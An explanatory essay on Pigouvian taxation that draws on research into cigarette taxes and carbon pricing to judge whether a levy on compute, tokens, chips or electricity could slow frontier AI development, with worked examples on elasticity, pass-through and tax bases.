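# What carbon prices, tobacco taxes and other corrective levies teach about slowing frontier AI with a tax

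## What a corrective levy does and what an AI levy would have to slow

A corrective levy is a tax that makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. Governments tax cigarettes, petrol, alcohol and carbon emissions at least partly for this reason. Economists often call such taxes Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who set out the reasoning in 1920. By 2026 politicians and researchers had proposed many similar taxes on artificial intelligence. Many of these have little to do with how fast the technology advances, but some people want a levy that would slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time and the few companies that train them.

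Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. The two differ when A, while doing paid work for B, also helps or harms people outside the deal. His examples include a landowner whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's field, and the drink trade, which doesn't pay for the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. A and B cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the people harmed are not party to it. Pigou therefore argued that the state could tax activities that attract too much private investment and pay bounties for those that attract too little.

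### A worked example

Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the surrounding town. Each unit costs the factory $40 to make (the private cost), and competition keeps the price at $40 too. The smoke from each unit costs the neighbours another $20 in laundry and doctors' bills (the external cost). At $40 the factory sells 60 units, and each $1 increase in price reduces sales by one unit.

The last 20 of those units go to people who value them at between $40 and $60, while the full cost of each one, smoke included, is $60. Producing them leaves society $200 worse off (20 units with an average shortfall of $10), which economists call a deadweight loss. A tax of $20 a unit, equal to the external cost, raises the price to the full $60, so the buyers of those 20 units drop out and sales fall to 40. The remaining 40 units still do $800 of smoke damage, and the treasury collects $800.

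Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers react:

price elasticity = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

Here the price rose 50% and the quantity fell 33%, so the elasticity is about −0.67. Measuring both changes from their midpoints instead of their starting points gives −1.0. The choice of method hardly matters for small taxes, but it matters a lot for anyone applying an elasticity from modest price changes to a very large tax.

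Pass-through is the share of a tax that reaches the buyer as a higher price. It was 100% in the example only because every unit cost the same to make. If costs instead climb steadily with output, from almost nothing for the first unit to $40 for the sixtieth, the same $20 tax raises the price from $40 to $52 and cuts sales to 48. Pass-through is then 60%, because the factory drops its most expensive units first. A chip maker with wide margins might absorb part of a chip tax to keep a large customer, and an AI laboratory would then face a price rise smaller than the tax.

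The tax base is what the tax office counts, such as packs, tonnes or kilowatt-hours. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) say the base of a corrective tax should track the harm, or the closest measurable stand-in, and should be something the taxpayer can still reduce.

The rate can be specific (a fixed sum per unit) or ad valorem (a percentage of the price). A specific rate of $20 and an ad valorem rate of 50% raise the same amount per unit while the factory charges $40 before tax. If falling costs halve that price, the specific tax still adds $20, but the ad valorem tax adds only $10. AI would be an extreme case. Providers bill for AI by the token, a fragment of text that the models process. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats one critic's observation, which its own model cannot test, that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year.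 At that pace, a fixed charge equal to 3% of today's price would be six times the price in a year.

A tax set by Pigou's reasoning does not necessarily slow the activity. The right rate in the example is $20 however strongly buyers respond to price. If all 60 buyers would happily pay $200, the tax raises revenue but sales stay at 60. By Pigou's standard the tax still succeeds, because the buyers gain more than the neighbours lose, but it fails if the purpose is to slow the activity. Companies that expect enormous returns from the next AI model may well behave like these buyers.

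The same reasoning could also justify subsidizing AI development instead of taxing it. Pigou put scientific research and invention first among the activities that private investors underfund, because much of the benefit goes to the public, and his remedy was a bounty. A corrective levy on AI development should therefore equal the harm developers don't pay for minus the benefit they don't capture. By this logic, anyone who thinks the benefit is larger should want a subsidy. The case for slowing frontier AI depends on harms large enough to outweigh the usual argument for encouraging invention. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk, such as losing control of AI systems or their use to build biological weapons, among AI's external costs, because developers keep the gains from frontier models while everyone shares the danger. But they also describe the probability and the expected harm as inherently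 speculative, which makes it hard to set a tax rate based on that harm.

### Four aims under one name

Proposals for AI taxes mix at least four aims, and a design that serves one can be useless for another.

Many proposals to tax AI are about revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, worry that automation will erode the tax base, and they propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. They present it as a response to economic risks, in contrast to the capability risks that most AI safety research addresses. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gathers proposals to tax capital income, wealth, robots, chips and tokens, and examines how such taxes affect inequality. In its model, a tax on capital narrows income gaps in the short run if the government pays out the proceeds as a universal basic income, and widens them if it spends the proceeds on an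 AI subsidy.

A second group wants to slow the loss of jobs. A robot tax, as the National Law Review describes it, would remove the tax advantage a firm gains when it replaces an employee with a machine. Pigou's work offers this group little support. He argued that when a better method undercuts existing producers, their loss is not a social cost, because buyers gain as much from the lower price. He was writing about the owners of canals and gasworks, not office workers, but Faivre and Cen also concede that replacing labour is not in itself an externality. They base their case on spillovers such as lost payroll taxes and a heavier burden on public support.

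Data centres also impose costs on the places around them. Faivre and Cen cite the utility AEP Ohio, which told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on electricity or water could pay for grid upgrades or compensate residents, and would give operators a reason to use less.

The remaining aim, slowing the growth of frontier capability, is the standard for judging a levy here. A levy works if the most capable models arrive later than they would have without it. Revenue, saved jobs and cheaper electricity may be welcome, but they are side effects.

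A levy that achieves one of these aims can work against another. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxing data-centre electricity, carbon emissions or each company's computation to penalise inefficiency. If a laboratory responds by training the same model with half the computation, it uses less electricity, which helps a town short of power. But it has also improved its algorithmic efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of computation, and better algorithms are one of the main drivers of progress at the frontier.

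### What each base touches

"Compute" is the usual shorthand for the computation that goes into developing or running AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. R&D compute is everything a developer uses for research, experiments and training, as opposed to serving customers. A levy could attach at any of these points:

| Base | What it reaches | What it misses, or catches as well |
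|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | The computation that produces a released model | Misses experiments, failed runs and the making of synthetic data |
| R&D compute | Experiments and training together, and so most work on better algorithms | Misses ideas that arrive from published research and rival firms |
| Tokens | Customers' use of finished models | Misses training, and also a laboratory's own use of its models if only sales count |
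| Chips | Everything that runs on AI hardware | Catches cloud customers, recommender systems and scientific models |
| Electricity | The running of data centres | Catches the same users, plus computing unrelated to AI |
| Revenue | Whatever the company sells | Misses research that has not yet led to a product |

Calero reports in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs make up only about a tenth of total R&D compute, though they look like the natural target for a levy because they produce the new models. He notes that this figure comes from one estimate for one laboratory in one year, plus some evidence from Chinese companies operating at a smaller scale.

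Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, based its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports of the company's spending and Epoch's own calculations of what the released models cost to train. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) added two Chinese developers, using their stock-market filings. They estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The sample is still only three companies, the error bars are wide, and the two Chinese developers each spent less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP.

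A tax that doubled the price of compute for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have cost it about $500 million and raised its R&D compute bill by about a tenth. OpenAI could have avoided some of that cost by moving work into untaxed experiments. Progress also doesn't always require a larger final run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so OpenAI would have paid less for the newer model under a per-FLOP levy on final runs.

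Taxing large training runs could still slow releases, because a developer cannot release a new base model without a final run. It could also slow research because, as Calero notes, many algorithmic advances show their value only at large scale. He nonetheless prefers to restrict all R&D compute, using hard caps and a progressive tax that starts above a threshold high enough to spare small firms.

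Faivre and Cen observe that a tax on tokens or on paid access to models mostly misses the upstream work that creates the models. The tax might still slow that work indirectly, as Calero grants, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for research. But this effect is slow, and a laboratory with patient investors can train models at a loss for years.

A tax on chips or electricity has the opposite fault, because it would reach nearly everything else along with frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. These numbers are more tentative than Epoch's usual data, and the labs' share includes compute used to serve customers. If they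 are roughly right, a flat worldwide chip tax in 2025 would have fallen mainly on firms that were not advancing the frontier. This objection may weaken, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

### Why a FLOP is not a tonne of carbon

Most people who propose a corrective tax have carbon in mind as the model. Carbon suits such a tax unusually well because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether it comes from a cement works or a family car. One rate therefore suits every emitter, and what a firm owes rises in proportion to its emissions. Calero contrasts carbon with computing, where a FLOP spent on frontier research is not interchangeable with one spent in a startup.

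Two companies might use the same amount of compute on a training run, one producing a model that can do something no earlier model could and the other matching a model that went on sale last year. A tax per FLOP would charge them equally. Yet if the worry is what AI systems might do beyond some level of capability, the first company has brought that level closer for the whole world, while the second has changed rather little.

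Each advance by the leading company also makes it cheaper for others to follow. Followers learn from publications and rumours, can train on the leader's outputs, and sometimes need only know that something is possible. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. On that timetable, a levy that delays the leader also delays the followers, but one that delays only the followers does little to postpone the first appearance of a dangerous capability.

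Followers still add risk. Misuse becomes more likely as more people get access to a model, and a close rival gives the leader a reason to hurry. Calero acknowledges that limits that bind only the leaders let more companies converge on the same level, which makes some kinds of risk worse. The claim that harm is concentrated at the frontier is therefore strongest for loss of control and the first appearance of a dangerous capability, and much weaker for misuse.

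A uniform tax corrects unequal harms only partly. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, studied petrol taxes as a remedy for vehicle pollution, where harm per gallon and drivers' response to price both vary from car to car. They found that even the best single rate removed less than a third of the deadweight loss. Nobody has made the equivalent calculation for AI, but if harm per FLOP varies more between a record-setting run and a routine one than harm per gallon varies between two cars, a uniform compute tax should do worse.

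A rate that rises with closeness to the frontier would fit the harm better. It would have to be adjusted as the frontier advances, because a training run that set a record last year is routine now. It would also apply to very few taxpayers. A carbon tax is useful because it leads the emitters who can cut back most cheaply to do so, without the state having to know which of the millions they are. An AI levy would lose much of that advantage, because perhaps half a dozen companies could set the next record, and a government could deal with each one individually.

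## Estimating the response from the record of cigarette taxes

Economists have spent decades measuring how smokers react to cigarette taxes. In high-income countries they usually find a price elasticity of about −0.4, so a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%. The methods and mistakes in this research are useful to anyone estimating the response to an AI levy, who will face many of the same problems. The elasticity itself is a poor guide because AI companies buy compute for very different reasons.

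### Isolating the effect of the tax

When smoking falls after a tax rise, it may have fallen anyway, so researchers compare places that raised the tax with places that didn't. Suppose two states each sell 100 packs per adult in a year, and then one of them raises its tax. The next year it sells 90 packs per adult and the other state sells 96. Researchers attribute 4 packs of the fall to things that affected both states, such as a national health campaign, and the remaining 6 to the tax. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

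With many states and years, the comparison becomes a regression. Adda and Cornaglia (2005), in *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption and Smoking Intensity*, used this one for smokers in the United States (leaving out the constant and the error term):

log(cigarettes smoked) = b × log(state tax) + state effect + year effect + personal characteristics

The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states. In 1988 North Carolina taxed a pack at about 3 cents and Minnesota at 55, and the two states differ in many other ways. The year effect absorbs national trends. The estimate then relies on changes in tax within each state. The coefficient b is the percentage change in smoking for each 1% change in tax. Adda and Cornaglia used taxes instead of prices because sellers set prices partly in response to demand, so prices can be an effect of smoking as well as a cause.

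The method fails if something else that affects smoking changes in the same state at the same time. In *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation*, DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim (2022) describe two decades in which governments combined taxes with smoking bans in bars, restaurants and workplaces, and with rules meant to make tobacco less appealing. If a state raises its tax and bans smoking in bars in the same year, its sales reflect only the combined effect. E-cigarettes also became much easier to buy, which gave smokers an alternative they lacked when economists made many of the older estimates.

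Estimating the response is even harder in studies of a single country, because they have no comparison group. Felsinger and Groman (2022), in *Price Policy and Taxation as Effective Strategies for Tobacco Control*, used yearly data for Austria from 1997 to 2015 and estimated an elasticity of −0.66, which was not statistically significant. After they left out two unusual years and removed one variable, the estimate was −0.69 and significant. The estimate barely changed, but a result that is significant only after such adjustments is weak evidence. A national AI levy would produce a similar but probably shorter data series.

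Sales figures also combine several reactions. Some smokers quit, some young people never start, and some people keep smoking but buy less. Surveys can separate whether people smoke from how much they smoke, but the second measure is easy to misread. If five people smoke 10 cigarettes a day and five smoke 20, the average is 15. If a tax then persuades two of the lighter smokers to quit, the average among the other eight rises to 16.25, even though nobody is smoking more. The effect on young people who never start is even harder to detect, because it makes little difference to adult smoking rates until years later.

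The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), graded the evidence on each of these reactions in *Effectiveness of Tax and Price Policies for Tobacco Control* (2011). IARC gave its top grade, "sufficient evidence", to the claims that price rises caused by taxes reduce total tobacco use, make adults less likely to smoke, prompt users to quit and lower consumption among those who continue.

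### From a tax rise to a fall in sales

Estimates for high-income countries have been fairly stable. Tobacco in Australia's *Price elasticity of demand for tobacco products* lists a 1999 World Bank review that found a 10% price rise reduced consumption by 4%, a 2003 analysis of 86 studies with a mean reduction of 4.8%, and the IARC review, which put the reduction at about 4%. Estimates for poorer countries have fallen. The World Bank's figure was 8%, but Tobacconomics' *Tobacco Taxation Can Reduce Tobacco Consumption and Help Achieve Sustainable Development Goals* (2018) gives an average of 5% for low- and middle-income countries. Tobacco Tactics' *Price and Tax* gives a range of 5% to 8%.

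*The effect of cigarette price increase on the cigarette consumption in Taiwan* describes a tax scheme that Taiwan introduced on 1 January 2002. The scheme added a health and welfare tax of NT$5 a pack to existing taxes of NT$11.8, an increase of 42%. After the increase, taxes made up about 40% of the retail price, which implies a price of roughly NT$42. If sellers passed on the whole NT$5, the price rose from roughly NT$37, or by 13.5%. With a price elasticity of −0.4, sales would fall by 5.4%.

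Tobacco in Australia's *Why increasing tobacco prices matters* notes that pass-through can be more or less than 100%, depending on the brand and the market. The predicted fall in Taiwan would have been 3.2% if sellers had passed on only NT$3, and 6.5% if they had taken the opportunity to raise prices by NT$6.

In this example a 42% tax rise cuts sales by 5.4%, so the elasticity is −0.4 with respect to the price but only about −0.13 with respect to the tax. Confusing the two can lead to misjudging a levy. The gap between them depends on how much of the price is tax. In Adda and Cornaglia's American data, a 1% rise in the tax raised prices by 0.15%. In the 40 countries where WHO found in 2024 that tax made up at least 75% of the retail price, a 1% tax rise would raise prices by at least 0.75% if fully passed on. A new AI levy would start from a tax of zero, from which a percentage change is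 undefined, so its designers would have to work with the change in price.

Large price changes cause a further difficulty. *The effect of imposing a higher, uniform tobacco tax in Vietnam* simulated replacing tax rates of 25% on the cheapest cigarettes and 45% on the next category with a single rate of 65%. The price of the cheapest cigarettes would rise by 32%. Using an estimated elasticity of −1.41, far above the usual range, the study predicted that their sales would fall by 46%.

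That prediction roughly multiplies a 32% price increase by an elasticity of 1.41, which gives a fall in sales of about 45%. If each 1% increase in price instead removes about 1.4% of the remaining sales, sales fall by about 32%. For a levy that doubled the price of compute, an elasticity of −0.4 would predict a 40% fall in purchases by simple multiplication and a 24% fall by compounding. Evidence from price increases of 10% can't show which is closer to the truth.

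### The case for a smaller response

Some economists doubt that adults respond even this much. In *Do Higher Tobacco Taxes Reduce Adult Smoking?*, Callison and Kaestner (2012) used national survey data and a paired form of difference-in-differences to study recent, large tax rises in the United States, where any effect should have been easiest to see. Higher taxes were associated with less smoking, but the association was small and usually not statistically significant. They concluded that taxes would have to rise by around 100% to reduce adult smoking by as much as 5%.

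Callison and Kaestner's result is closer to the consensus than it looks, because they measured the response to the tax on cigarettes rather than to the price. If tax made up 15% of the price, doubling it would raise the price by 15%, and a 5% fall in smoking would mean a price elasticity of −0.33. If tax made up 30% of the price, the elasticity would be −0.17. Their result covers only adults, so it leaves out teenagers who never start smoking because cigarettes cost too much.

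Even so, the difference matters when setting a rate. Cutting consumption by 20% takes a 50% price rise at an elasticity of −0.4 and a 100% rise at −0.2, by simple multiplication. Tobacconomics' *Tobacco Tax Increases Remain Most Effective Policy for Reducing Tobacco Use* (2017) repeats the conclusion of the US National Cancer Institute and WHO that higher taxes and prices are "the single most consistently effective tool" against tobacco use. That can be true even if Callison and Kaestner are right, since a tax can work more reliably than other policies and still need very high rates to achieve much.

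### Why the response grows over time

Smokers react more strongly to a lasting price rise after several years than in the first, partly because smoking is a habit. People who smoked less last year tend to want less this year, so one cut leads to another. IARC's *Tax, price and aggregate demand for tobacco products* explains that economists used to account for this by adding the previous year's smoking to their regressions. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a model of "rational addiction", in which smokers also cut down now if they expect cigarettes to cost more later.

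Adda and Cornaglia quote estimates of this kind from a 1994 study by Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy. Leaving out the other terms, the equation is:

this year's smoking = −1.39 × price + 0.42 × last year's smoking + 0.13 × next year's smoking

Suppose the price unexpectedly rises by one unit and stays there. Smoking eventually settles at a constant level, so the total fall is 1.39 ÷ (1 − 0.42 − 0.13), or about 3.1 units. Solving the equation year by year gives a fall of 1.7 units in the first year and 2.5 by the second, so a government that judged the tax after one year would see little more than half of its effect.

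Those exact proportions are somewhat doubtful. IARC describes a study by Auld and Grootendorst (2002) that applied the standard method to groceries and found that milk, eggs and oranges were rationally addictive, with milk more addictive than cigarettes. But the general pattern doesn't depend on smokers planning ahead. Simple habit also produces it, as does the slow arrival of generations in which fewer people start smoking.

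### Smokers who drew more from each cigarette

All these estimates count cigarettes, but the harm comes from what smokers inhale. Smokers can get more nicotine from each cigarette by taking more puffs, inhaling more deeply, blocking the ventilation holes in the filter or switching to a stronger brand. Adda and Cornaglia looked for this in a large American health survey that recorded how many cigarettes people smoked and measured their cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine has a half-life of about 20 hours, so it is a better record of regular smoking than nicotine, which disappears from the blood within hours.

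Adda and Cornaglia found that when taxes rose by 1%, smokers smoked 0.20% fewer cigarettes but drew 0.47% more nicotine from each one. Their total nicotine intake didn't fall detectably. Heavier smokers compensated more. In a later wave of the survey, which also recorded the type of cigarette, the effect was smaller, and it hardly changed when they allowed for the cigarettes' strength and length. That suggests people were mainly smoking the same cigarettes more intensively.

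The average nicotine per cigarette could also have risen because light smokers quit, even if the others smoked as before. To check this, Adda and Cornaglia repeated the analysis on people who had started smoking before the age of 17, who were less likely to quit, and got similar results. In the *American Economic Review*, they argued that the findings called into question whether tax increases were useful at all (Adda and Cornaglia 2006).

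The original estimates were fragile. In *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption, and Smoking Intensity* (2012), a comment on the original article, Abrevaya and Puzzello re-examined the evidence with a larger sample from the same years and stricter statistical tests. They argued that taxes within each state had changed too little to support precise estimates. Adding the tobacco-growing states, where taxes were low and seldom changed, made the apparent compensation much smaller.

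In their reply, Adda and Cornaglia (2013) accepted some of the criticism and extended the data to 2006, which raised the number of state-and-year combinations from 60 to 147. They also switched to the previous year's tax, because many people in the survey had given their answers before the new rate applied. Here are the original results beside those from the reply that use the survey's sampling weights:

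| Effect of a 1% higher tax on people who still smoke | Original, 1988–1994 | Reply, 1988–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes smoked | −0.20% | −0.09% |
| Nicotine drawn from each cigarette | +0.47% | +0.07% |
| Total nicotine | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The later estimate of compensation was about a seventh of the first, but the estimated fall in cigarettes was smaller too. On the later figures, smokers still made up for roughly three-quarters of the cigarettes they gave up, though the margins of error are so wide that the true share could be anything from a small part to all of them.

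These results describe people who kept smoking, and they show that a tax office counting packs would overestimate the tax's benefit to that group. This doesn't mean that cigarette taxes fail, since a person who quits because of the tax avoids nearly all of the nicotine and tar.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers can compensate in a similar way. A smoker's nicotine intake is the number of cigarettes multiplied by the nicotine drawn from each. Similarly, researchers define effective compute in AI development as physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a levy led a laboratory to use 20% less compute and make its algorithms 25% more efficient than they would otherwise have been, effective compute would be unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The levy would look successful in the tax records, but the next model could arrive on the same date.

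Compensation could be a bigger problem for AI than it is for tobacco. A cigarette contains only so much nicotine, and one smoker's deeper inhaling doesn't help other smokers get more. A better algorithm can spread to other companies, and it remains useful if the government later repeals the levy. On the other hand, developers need compute to find better algorithms, so a levy on all R&D compute would also make this kind of compensation more expensive, whereas smokers pay nothing extra to inhale more deeply. We can't tell from the cigarette studies which of these differences matters more.

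The elasticity itself is much less likely to carry over, because a smoker's budget is limited in a way that a leading AI company's may not be. In the Vietnamese study, the poorest two-fifths of the population had an elasticity of −1.77 and the richest two-fifths −1.17, which is consistent with people reacting more when the extra cost takes a larger share of their income. Rising incomes can also cancel out the effect of a tax. *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*, the Pan American Health Organization's summary of WHO's latest tobacco report, says that 134 countries have failed to make cigarettes less affordable.

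How much a levy would reduce an AI developer's compute purchases depends heavily on whether investors will cover it. If OpenAI's $5 billion budget for R&D compute in 2024 had been fixed, a levy that raised the price of compute by 25% would have cut the amount the company could buy by 20%. If investors had supplied another $1.25 billion, it could have bought as much as before. The reduction could also exceed 20% if the higher price led the company to spend more of its money on researchers or data. Studies of household spending on cigarettes cannot show which of these responses a government should expect.

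Tobacco consumption responds more to a tax in the long run than in the short run, but the response to a levy on compute may not follow the same pattern. An AI company that already owns its chips, or has signed a long contract for them, can't easily cut its spending in the first year, so the levy might take time to have an effect. That would also give the company longer to find more efficient methods or raise more money. If the government announced a tax on new chips well in advance, companies could stock up before it took effect.

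The levy's effect would be hard to measure even after years in force. Tobacco researchers could average over thousands of smokers in dozens of states, while an AI levy might apply to half a dozen companies, any of which could change the overall result with one decision about its next model. If they all faced the same levy from the same day, researchers would have no similar untaxed companies to compare them with. A government could start the levy on different dates for different companies, much as American states changed their cigarette taxes at different times. But a delay for one company would also change what its rivals did, and even without that problem, six companies over five years would provide only 30 annual observations.

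## Estimating the response from the record of carbon prices

Carbon prices are a better guide than cigarette taxes to how AI developers might react, because they fall largely on companies, which can invest, change suppliers or redesign what they make. Most of the carbon prices that researchers have studied reduced emissions, typically by 4% to 15%. But in the best-documented cases, companies found a cleaner way to do the same work. If AI developers likewise found ways to do the same work with less compute, a levy meant to slow them down would fail.

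### Taxes and permit markets

A carbon tax charges emitters a fixed sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In a permit market, also called cap-and-trade or an emissions trading system, the government caps total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap and lets companies trade them.

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes a year. The first can cut up to 40 tonnes at €10 a tonne, while any cut at the second costs €50 a tonne. If the government gives each factory 80 permits, the first cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to the second for between €10 and €50 each. A tax of €30 a tonne would produce the same cut. But if the first factory's cost turned out to be €35 a tonne, neither factory would cut emissions under the tax, while the cap would still produce the 40-tonne cut at a higher permit price. *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green 2021) describes this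 as a choice between certainty about cost under a tax and certainty about quantity under a cap.

A government that chooses a tax therefore has to predict the response, and such predictions have often been too optimistic. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) compared 24 forecasting models with five estimates based on what happened after real policies began. Three of the five estimates showed weaker effects than 21 of the models predicted, though the other two were more favourable.

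To measure a policy's effect, evaluators have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. Many use difference-in-differences, as tobacco researchers do, and pair each company that pays the carbon price with a similar one that doesn't. When a whole country adopts the price, they often build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries. Suppose a country emitted 10 tonnes per person before its tax, and two untaxed countries emitted 8 and 12, so that an equal mix of the two also gives 10. If the mix later emits 11 tonnes per person and the taxed country 9.9, the evaluator attributes the 10% gap to the tax. The estimate is convincing only if the mix tracked the taxed country's emissions for many years before the tax. Even then, it includes the effect of anything else that happened only in the taxed country.

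### Two reviews that count differently

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, screened 16,748 articles and kept 80 that tried to isolate the effect of a carbon price. These contained 483 estimates for 21 schemes. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4%. The reductions were statistically significant for 17 of the schemes, where they ranged from 5% to 21%.

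Some of that apparent effect comes from publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find a significant effect. A small study finds one only if it overestimates the effect, so the estimates in published small studies are too high. To correct for this, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the estimates precise enough to have a good chance of detecting a real effect, about 30% of the total. The average reduction fell to 6.8% and the range fell to 4–15%.

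In an earlier review of 37 studies, Green concluded that carbon pricing generally reduces emissions by only 0% to 2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues call the reductions they found "substantially larger" than hers, but note that her methods don't allow a formal comparison.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the units match. A carbon price might cut a country's emissions to 90 million tonnes a year for ten years, when they would otherwise have been 100 million. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues would record a 10% reduction, because they measure the lasting gap between actual emissions and what they would have been. Dividing that gap by ten years gives 1% a year. Green's tables contain conversions of this kind. For example, one study found that plants in the European Union's permit market emitted about 10% less between 2005 and 2012, which she lists as an average of 1.42%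 a year.

This conversion can make an effect look too small. Bayer and Aklin found that the EU market cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016. Green also converts this estimate into about 0.5% a year. But 1.2 billion tonnes is 3.8% of about 32 billion, roughly what the EU emitted over the whole period, so emissions in a typical year were already 3.8% lower than they would have been.

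The reviews also differ in substance. Green's sample contains no studies of China's pilot permit markets, which supplied 35 of the 80 articles in the later review and showed larger reductions than average. She also gives more weight to effects on total emissions, and a 10% cut among plants that produce 45% of a region's emissions is only a 4.5% cut for the region. Her pessimism about speed still holds after the units are corrected. She cites an estimate that the average large economy would have to cut emissions by 11.3% every year to limit warming to 1.5°C, so even a lasting 10% reduction would be less than one year's required cut.

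The distinction between a one-off reduction and slower growth matters even more for AI. If a developer's compute would otherwise triple every year, a levy that permanently lowered it by 10% would delay the developer by about five weeks. A 21% reduction, the largest in the meta-analysis, would delay it by about eleven weeks. The levy would have to remove two-thirds of the developer's compute to delay it by a full year.

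### A higher price did not mean a bigger response

Carbon prices have varied a lot, and the size of the price turns out to be a poor guide to the size of the reduction. These are the average effects that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues report for four schemes before correcting for publication bias:

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Reduction in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in the northeastern United States (permits) | $3 | 21% |
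| Chinese pilot markets (permits) | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| European Union (permits) | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia (tax) | $18 | 5.4% |

Raising a carbon price may still reduce emissions. About 91% of the variation in price was between schemes, which operated in very different economies, and there was little evidence on what happened when one scheme raised its price. Studies of ordinary fuel prices suggest that a 1% increase eventually reduces fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85%. For carbon prices, *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (2024) quotes an estimate of 0.5% lower emissions growth for each $10 a tonne, but describes it as imprecise.

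Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that cutting emissions was cheaper in China than in Europe. The American scheme started at about the same time as the shale boom, which made natural gas much cheaper, so a price of $3 may have been enough to get power companies to make a change that was already attractive. A government cannot infer from either result what the same price would do elsewhere. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, notes that in one meta-analysis 97% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. An average of such different results is a weak basis for predicting the effect of the next scheme, and an even weaker one for predicting the effect of a tax on compute.

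### French factories, Swedish drivers and British power stations

The EU's permit market opened in 2005 and covers industrial plants that can burn fuel at a rate of 20 megawatts or more. A firm with plants of 25 and 5 megawatts is therefore in the market, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not, though both have the same total capacity. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) used such differences to match 149 French manufacturers in the market with similar firms outside it.

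Firms in the market cut their emissions by 14% between 2005 and 2007, and by 16% between 2008 and 2012, relative to their matches. Their output and employment didn't fall detectably. They had invested in more efficient equipment, such as boilers, and managers at French firms also described recovering waste heat and improving lighting. Colmer and colleagues explain this with a model in which a firm can keep its old equipment and pay more to run it, or buy new equipment that is cheaper to run. When the carbon price is low, the firm keeps the old equipment and produces somewhat less. Above a certain price, the firm switches and may then produce more than before. The French data fit this pattern fairly well. The gap in emissions narrowed towards 2012, but emissions per euro of output stayed lower.

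The French result is open to some doubt. When Colmer and colleagues required very close matches, they lost almost half of their sample and the reductions were no longer statistically significant. Green reviews an earlier French study that attributed the cuts mainly to cleaner fuels, whereas Colmer and colleagues found no sign of fuel switching. For German manufacturers, Green lists a study that found a reduction of 25% to 28%, while Colmer and colleagues cite a later one that found none.

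Swedish drivers had fewer ways to avoid the cost. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and began charging value-added tax on transport fuel at around the same time. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden with a synthetic control built from other OECD members and found that transport emissions were almost 11% lower than they would have been without the two taxes. Green reports that the carbon tax alone lowered them by 6.3%. Yu (2023), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, used the same method for Norway and found a reduction of only 2.4%.

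Andersson also found that drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to ordinary changes in the price of petrol. He told the American Economic Association that one possible reason is that drivers expect a market price to fall again but seldom expect a tax to. If AI companies think the same way, an estimate based on their reaction to temporary swings in chip prices would understate their response to a permanent levy.

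Britain's experience shows how much a good alternative can matter. In 2013 the government added a carbon tax, the Carbon Price Support, to what power stations already paid for EU permits. The rate rose from €5.9 a tonne in 2013 to €26 in 2017 (Leroutier 2021). Between 2012 and 2017, coal's share of electricity generation fell from 40% to 7% and the power sector's emissions fell by 57%.

The tax did not cause all of this. *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (Leroutier, 2022) estimated that emissions in an average year between 2013 and 2017 were 20% to 26% lower than those of a synthetic control built from other European countries. Power companies ran dirty plants less often and closed some of them, including plants that European air-quality rules had already put at risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Leroutier attributed at least 80% of a 26% gap to the tax. Other estimates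 differ widely. Green quotes a reduction of 41% to 49% from a 2019 draft by Leroutier, and one of 6.2% from a machine-learning study of the years to 2016.

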